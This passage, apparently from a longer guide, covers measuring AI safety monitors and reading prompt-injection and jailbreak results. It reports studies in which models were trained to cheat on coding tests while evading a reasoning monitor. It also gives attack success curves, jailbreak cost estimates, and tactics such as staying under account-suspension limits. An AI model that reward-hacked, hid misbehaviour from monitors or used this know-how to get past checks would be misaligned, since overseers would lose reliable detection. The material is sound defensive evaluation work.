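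A third monitor failed because during training it read the model's activations at a different point from the one used in the earlier check. Its score was almost zero from the start. The model cheated at least 95% of the time in all three runs. Developers should therefore check that a monitor still flags known bad examples in the exact setting where it will run.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained a model to cheat on programming tests without alerting a monitor that read its reasoning. They selected a version that did this often. It cheated on 86.3% of problems, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. Including false alarms, the monitor flagged fewer than 2% of all outputs, so its flag rate alone would have made the model look nearly harmless. Further training without feedback from the monitor partly reversed the damage, raising detection to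 37% and reducing cheating to 27%. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* (2026) also reports that open models trained on a combined task and monitor reward could produce harmless-looking reasoning while still misbehaving.

Developers may still have good reason to train on such signals. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that they should be more open to doing so, because training on imperfect measures of good behaviour can help produce good behaviour. It accepts that this training also partly rewards hidden misbehaviour. The monitor used in training can't show which effect is stronger in a given case, so the developer needs a check that wasn't used in training and, where possible, measures the behaviour directly, as Zhou and Tao's hidden tests did. A second monitor is a weaker check because it may have the same blind spots as the first.

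### Rationing and replacing held-out attacks

Developers may lose little by strictly limiting testing. Storf and colleagues tried 15 prompts on each of three language models acting as monitors and chose the best combinations using artificial data. On 7,500 held-out records from more realistic settings, the chosen monitors averaged detection rates of 85% and 87% across false alarm rates from zero to 20%. Further tuning by hand or with automatic tools significantly improved the results in only one case and sometimes made them worse. This suggests trying a modest number of varied designs and saving most of the held-out attacks for later.

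A developer could manage the attacks as follows.

1. Split them by scenario or attack family into a development set, a checking set and a final set. Someone who doesn't work on the monitor should keep the checking and final sets.
2. Before the first check, write down the claim, the maximum number of versions and the number of misses allowed. To support a claim of more than 99% detection with 1,000 independent attacks, the limit is four misses for one version, two for up to ten versions and one for up to 100.
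3. Tune the monitor on the development set, and submit a version for checking only if it does better there. Return only pass or fail, and count every check, including those that automatic tuning tools make.
4. Stop at the first pass. Run that version once on the final set and report the result together with the number of checks.
5. Retire the checking set after a pass, when the developer reaches the maximum number of versions, or as soon as anyone working on the monitor learns which attacks it missed. Retire the final set after its single use. Both can then join the development set.
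6. Replace retired attacks with new ones from the same source, and add a separate set from new sources, such as recent incidents and red-teaming. Report the two results separately. Run the previous monitor on the new final set as well, so that a harder set doesn't look like a worse monitor.
7. If the monitor's scores have influenced the model's training, measure the monitor's miss rate again on the retrained model, using a separate check to decide which outputs are harmful.

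## Reading published results and writing the report

Developers rarely publish a monitor's miss rate on its own. Most published figures describe a model together with some of its safeguards, so an attack may have failed because a monitor flagged it, the model refused, or the model ignored it. These figures still show how an attacker's chances grow with repeated attempts on real systems, and which details a reader needs before comparing two results.

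### Success within 15, 25 and 100 attempts

Some of the most detailed figures concern prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security testing company. In each of its 28 scenarios, an agent working on an ordinary task comes across a hidden instruction to do something harmful, such as leaking private data. The benchmark contains 1,130 attacks from a public red-teaming competition, chosen because they worked on several models. A single attack succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5, and at least one of 15 succeeded 2.0% of the time.

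The independence formula predicts 3.0% for 15 attempts. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, because any rate that rounds to 0.2% is at least 0.15%, which would give at least 2.2%. The table makes the same comparison for other results. Its last column gives the effective number of attempts, which is the number of independent attempts that would produce the published figure.

| System tested | Attempts | Success on one attempt | Success within all attempts | Independence formula | Effective number |
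|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% | 8.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 4.7% | 63% | 99% | 21 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% | about 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% | 7 |
| CAISI's agent | 25 | 57% | 80% | over 99.9% | 2 |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from Anthropic's 2025 system card for that model. They are from an earlier benchmark, so they can't be used to measure how much Claude has improved since. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, come from the Opus 5 card. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards, but it tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include such safeguards.

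Extra attempts can add little when they are similar. CAISI repeated each of its agent hijacking attacks 25 times, so the attempts differed only through randomness in the agent's output. An attack that failed once often failed again, and 25 attempts achieved about as much as two independent ones would have.

Differences between scenarios can have the same effect. Suppose attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 7.7% of the time in 61% of scenarios and never in the rest. The success rate would then be 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 61% for 100, close to the published figures. A Beta distribution that matches the published rates for one and ten attempts would give about 85% at 100 attempts, well above the published 63%. Three figures aren't enough to establish that some scenarios were impossible to break, but the curve appears to have been levelling off.

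Another test in the Opus 5 card shows how unevenly successes can be spread across scenarios. An attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios where the agent operates a computer through its graphical interface. With extended reasoning on and no monitor, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, or about 15 out of 2,800, all in a single scenario. The independence formula would predict at least one success in 66% of scenarios, but the measured share was 7%.

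### When the same model gets a different result

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, uses a larger version of the Gray Swan benchmark, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The attack success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% at one attempt, 0.7% at ten and 1.0% at 15, compared with 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8% against Opus 5. The Opus 5 rate at 15 attempts was more than double its July figure, although the model was the same.

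The benchmark had new scenarios and attacks, and Anthropic now ran its models with classifiers that send some cybersecurity and biology requests to an older model. For Fable 5.1, attacks succeeded about as often on the older model as on the new one, so the new attacks and scenarios are the more likely explanation for the increase.

The small percentages in the Fable 5.1 results are also based on very few successes. Attacks succeeded in five of 7,124 runs, or 0.07%. From that rate, the independence formula predicts 0.7% for ten attempts and 1.0% for 15, which exactly match the published figures. But five successes are too few to show whether the formula holds. Even if every run were independent, the 95% interval for the success rate would be 0.02% to 0.16%, which corresponds to 0.3% to 2.4% at 15 attempts.

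On a different test, handing requests over to an older model greatly affected the results. Gray Swan trained its automated attacker, Shade, on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it against newer ones with 200 attempts per scenario. In July, 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, and 13 scenarios had at least one success. In September, 2.68% of attempts succeeded, and 27 scenarios had at least one success. By then, 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5 were being answered by Opus 4.8, which is much easier to attack. The result for Sonnet 5, which handed over no requests, hardly changed. A classifier meant to prevent one kind of misuse had apparently made the whole system more vulnerable to another.

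Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. On the same 40 scenarios, the success rate per attempt against Opus 5 rose from 2.68% to 90.93%. The ranking of models also changed, since the old attacker broke Fable 5.1 more often than Opus 5 (9.26% against 2.68%) and the new one broke Opus 5 more often (90.93% against 56.87%). Anthropic considers the new test far more generous to the attacker than real conditions, because Gray Swan trained Shade on the scenarios it was tested on. Even so, the old result alone gave readers no reason to expect the new one.

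A wrong setting can also change a result. Gray Swan discovered that runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier cards had used extended reasoning. In the July results for the computer-use test, 0.39% of attempts against Opus 5 labelled "without thinking" succeeded, all in one scenario. In the September results, which used the correct setting, 3.57% succeeded, across four scenarios. The September runs also included the hand-over to older models, so the setting may not explain all of the increase.

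Published figures go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, which appeared three weeks after the Fable 5.1 card, describes the model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it covers. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor to Fable 5.1. A company choosing a model should look for figures on the exact version it plans to use.

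### What a monitor adds over 200 attempts

Anthropic also publishes results with and without its prompt injection probes, which are monitors that read material from tools, such as web pages and files, before the model acts on it. Comparing the two sets of results comes close to measuring a monitor's own contribution. The table shows results for the stronger Shade attacker, with extended reasoning on.

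| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 36 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

For Opus 5, the probes stopped about 80% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but an attacker with 200 attempts still broke every scenario. The probes therefore look very useful in the first pair of columns and almost useless in the second. Either conclusion can be right, depending on how many attempts the operator allows. With an 18% success rate per attempt, an attacker limited to one try usually fails.

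Dividing the second column by the first gives a rough miss rate for the probes on attacks that work against the model. It is 20% for Opus 5 but 81% for Sonnet 5. The attacks that work against Sonnet 5 may be the ones that look least like attacks, in which case the probes and the model tend to fail on the same attacks. The probes may also work differently on different models. Either way, an operator can't assume that a miss rate measured with one model holds for another.

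The probes did better against the weaker version of Shade, where they reduced the number of scenarios broken on Opus 5 from 27 to 11. An older result falls between these two. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 card for Opus 4.6 listed attack success rates in computer use of 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts, which fell to 57.1% with safeguards on. The two 200-attempt rates match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios, and Anthropic's later computer-use tests had 14 scenarios. If that test also used 14, the 95% interval for the rate with safeguards would be 29% to 82%.

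The same card reported a success rate of zero for coding over 200 attempts. In browser tests of Opus 5, attacks also never succeeded across 129 scenarios, with ten attempts each, when Anthropic turned on its strongest safeguards, which add a second classifier that can block the agent's actions. Counting scenarios instead of attempts, the exact formula for results without a miss shows that an attacker could break at most 2.3% of similar scenarios within ten attempts, at 95% confidence. This is a strong result for that set of attacks, though professional red-teamers had developed them against other models.

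### A rate per attempt or a price

Other organisations publish a single number for each model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the "chance of a break within one attempt" for 54 models asked to help with chemical or biological weapons. In November 2026, the chemical weapons figure was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

The success rate for one attempt is easy to measure and compare, but it is a poor guide to how often an attacker who keeps trying will succeed. Depending on how the successes are spread over the requests, 50 independent attempts at one request could succeed at least once from 1.4% to 51% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 5.7% to 95% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. Because these ranges overlap, the model that does better against one attempt could do worse against 50.

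Gray Swan's public competitions instead count every message from a participant as an attempt, so a jailbreak that takes ten messages has a success rate of at most 10% even if it always works. In one set of figures covering 26 models, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. But only 1,179 people, or 26%, ever succeeded. Participants sent over 1,200 messages each on average, so if they had all been equally skilled and persistent, practically all of them would have succeeded at least once. A few people must have produced most of the successes, so the average rate doesn't describe a typical participant or the most dangerous one.

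The same caution applies to the 2026 agent hijacking competition that CAISI described, where success per attempt ranged from 0.5% for the most robust model to 8.5% for the least. The 13 models faced about 19,000 attempts each on average, so even a 0.5% rate would produce nearly 100 successes. Every model was therefore almost certain to fail at least once, and knowing that they all did doesn't help anyone choose between them. The success rates do help, because an attacker needs about 138 independent attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once at 0.5%, but only about eight at 8.5%.

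The research nonprofit FAR.AI reports a price instead. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a toolkit that combines known jailbreak techniques into many different attacks. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models and estimated what an attacker with this toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58 for an attack that worked in every domain and $24 for cyberattacks alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one with its methods would cost over $14,000.

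Reporting a price removes the need to choose between counting messages, conversations or searches, and readers can compare it with what an attacker can afford. They can also turn it into a success curve. If $58 is the average cost and each dollar is equally likely to lead to success, an attacker who spends $174 has a 95% chance of finding a jailbreak for Grok 4.5. If the average for the two strongest models is at least $14,000, the same $174 gives at most a 1.2% chance.

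The price also depends on FAR.AI's definition of success. An attacker who needs only one harmful answer doesn't need a universal jailbreak and might pay much less. FAR.AI assumed a low-effort attacker, and on some models expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. The price covers finding an attack but not reusing it. An evaluator who uses this format should say whether the price includes the accounts an attacker would lose in the process, since accounts at $1,500 each could easily cost more than everything else.

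The most useful format for a monitor's results is the success curve, with an estimated price or number of accounts if the evaluator can provide one. Readers who have only the rate for one attempt can't reconstruct the curve, which already includes that rate.

### What an adequate report contains

An evaluator should give the following information, most of which fits in a page or two.

1. The unit of an attempt, what counts as a success, and the attempt budget. Without the unit, a reader can't compare Gray Swan's rate per message with its rate per attack.
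2. S(n) at several values of n, each with an interval. These should include one attempt, the number of flags the operator allows, and the full budget. The report should also give the raw counts and explain the averaging. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic gives success rates of 1.13% and 1.43% for two groups of runs that together make up the test, but 0.6% for one attempt overall. The overall figure must weight the runs differently, since an ordinary average of the two groups would lie between them.
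3. What the attackers knew and saw. "Adaptive" alone is too vague. In July, Anthropic called its browser test adaptive. The September card explains that the attacks came from tests against Opus 4.7 and that Anthropic then applied them to newer models.
4. The false alarm rate at the same threshold, on harmless cases like those the operator normally sees. A monitor that flags everything never misses an attack.
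5. The number of misses in each scenario. Fable 5.1's 1.0% at 15 attempts combines 4.1% for computer use, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tools, so a company that wants an agent to operate a computer should look at the first figure.
6. The attacks that the evaluator tried or collected but left out, and the reason. Choosing attacks that work on many models, as Gray Swan did, makes a benchmark harder than a random selection would, but it may leave out attacks that work on only one model.
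7. The stopping rule, and how many versions of the monitor the evaluator tested on the same attacks.
8. What happens after a flag, including how many flags an account can collect and how long a review takes.
9. The versions and settings of the monitor and of the model behind it, the threshold, and any other safeguards that were on.
10. Which figures the evaluator measured and which are projections, with the method of projection.

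Few readers will need every item, but each one can change a conclusion. The evaluator already has the information, and readers usually can't recover it later.

### A model report

The example below uses the counts from the earlier test with 50 scenarios, where S(100) was 20%. The monitor and all other details are invented. The interval for S(100) is the exact interval for 10 scenarios out of 50. It is slightly wider than the 10% to 32% that resampling gave. The other measured intervals come from resampling the scenarios.

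*Subject and method.* The evaluator tested version 3.2 of the monitor in November 2026, at the operator's production threshold. No other safeguards were on. The monitor reads a user's request and the model's answer. One attempt is one request with its answer. Reviewers confirmed before the test that every answer was harmful. An attempt succeeds if the monitor doesn't flag it.

Three security specialists wrote 100 attempts for each of 50 harmful goals. They had a general description of the monitor but no access to it, and they saw no results until the test was over. Before the test, the evaluator removed 200 of their 5,200 drafts because the text was garbled or the answer was harmless.

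*Results.* The monitor missed 50 of 5,000 attempts, for a detection rate of 99%.

| Attempts at one goal | Chance of at least one miss | 95% interval | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.2% to 2% | Measured |
| 5 | 4% | 1% to 8% | Measured |
| 10 | 6.5% | 2% to 12% | Measured |
| 100 | 20% | 10% to 34% | Measured |
| 1,000 | about 35% | roughly 14% to 54% | Projected from a Beta distribution |

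The range for 1,000 attempts isn't an exact 95% interval, because it combines the ends of the interval for S(100) with the ends of the interval for the fitted curve's exponent. If the monitor can never miss in the scenarios where it missed nothing, the chance stays at about 20%.

The monitor caught every attempt in 40 of the 50 scenarios, missed two attempts in each of eight others, and missed 17 in each of the last two. An attacker who would accept any of the 50 goals and made two attempts at each would have a 66% chance of getting at least one attempt past the monitor.

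*False alarms.* The monitor flagged 20 of 2,000 harmless exchanges from ordinary traffic, or 1.0% (95% interval 0.6% to 1.5%).

The operator suspends an account at its fifth flag. An attacker with one account therefore has about a 4% chance of achieving one goal, and an attacker with 20 accounts that the operator can't link has about a 20% chance.

*Selection and stopping.* The evaluator fixed the scenarios, the number of attempts, the threshold and the exclusion rule in advance, and stopped when every attempt was complete. The evaluator tested only this version of the monitor on these attempts, and the developer hadn't seen them.

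The results support claims about people of similar skill who prepare single requests without feedback. They don't cover attackers who learn from flags, conversations in which harm builds up over several turns, or later versions of the monitor.

An operator who read only the 99% detection rate might expect an attacker who makes 100 attempts to succeed at least once 63% of the time, or might not think about repeated attempts at all. The full report shows that two scenarios account for 34 of the 50 misses, which suggests where to start improving the monitor. It also shows that limiting an attacker to one account would reduce the chance of success from 20% to 4%.

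### Whether full curves cost too much

According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release, and larger security tests are becoming too expensive because they use so much computing power. Asking testers for a success curve instead of a single rate may therefore seem unrealistic.

Once an evaluator has made repeated attempts on each scenario, however, the curve requires no more attempts. The same 5,000 attempts give S(1), S(10) and S(100). Anthropic's coding tests already make 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios, and the cards give the overall success rate and the number of scenarios broken. If the order of the attempts didn't matter, publishing the number of successes in each scenario would let anyone calculate every point on the curve between 1 and 200 attempts. For an attacker that improves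 with each attempt, the cards could instead list the attempt on which each scenario first broke.

An evaluator who can't afford 100 attempts per scenario can still learn a lot from ten. In the 50-scenario example, this would cut the total from 5,000 attempts to 500 and, at $2 per agent run, the cost from $10,000 to $1,000. The expected standard error of the miss rate would rise only from 0.48 to about 0.62 percentage points. The evaluator could measure S(10) directly but would have to project S(100) and label it as a projection. Running 100 attempts in each of five scenarios would also cost $1,000 but give a much less precise result.

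The objection is stronger for human red-teaming. Twenty independent searches of 40 hours each take 800 hours of expert work, and the success rate still has a wide interval. A developer with a week before release can't do that, but it can report the three or four searches it has time for, including the failed ones, with the hours and flags for each. That gives only a rough idea of the curve but is more informative than a detection rate on old attacks. Most of the other items on the list, such as the version, the threshold and the stopping rule, take minutes to write down.

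### Whether the results could help attackers

Attackers can also learn from a detailed report. An attacker could work out from the model report that 20 accounts at $1,500 each would give them a 20% chance of success for $30,000. Some would decide this isn't worth it, but others might be encouraged. A comparison between models could be more useful to them, because it shows which one to attack. FAR.AI expects that an attacker who fails against one model will probably try others.

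Keeping the results secret would offer limited protection because the weakest model costs so little to break. An attacker willing to spend $58 on a jailbreak can try all four models and find the weakest for a few hundred dollars. Some of the successful techniques came from public forums and code repositories that, according to FAR.AI, a person could find in about 15 minutes. Customers and regulators are less likely to run such tests themselves, so they would lose more from secrecy than a determined attacker would. Publication also pressures the developer of a weak model to improve it, and FAR.AI argues that known defences exist for every weakness it found.

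Secrecy is easier to justify for details that help someone carry out an attack. FAR.AI kept some of its attacks out of the leaderboard, and Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private, mainly so that developers don't train models on them. An evaluator can publish the number of misses in each scenario without describing the goals or the successful attempts. In the model report, readers need to know that two scenarios had 17 misses each, but if the report named them, attackers would know where to concentrate.

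Whether to publish the suspension rule is a harder question. Readers need it to convert S(n) into the risk from one account, but an attacker who knows that the fifth flag ends an account can stop after four flags and wait. If the operator hasn't already published the rule, the public version can give the chance of success for one account and for 20 accounts without the exact limit. The operator, a regulator or an independent auditor can have the full version, with the successful attempts, the scenario names and the suspension rule. If the test reveals a serious weakness that the developer can fix, the evaluator should give the developer a set period to do so before publishing, then rerun the successful attacks so that the report describes the monitor now in use.
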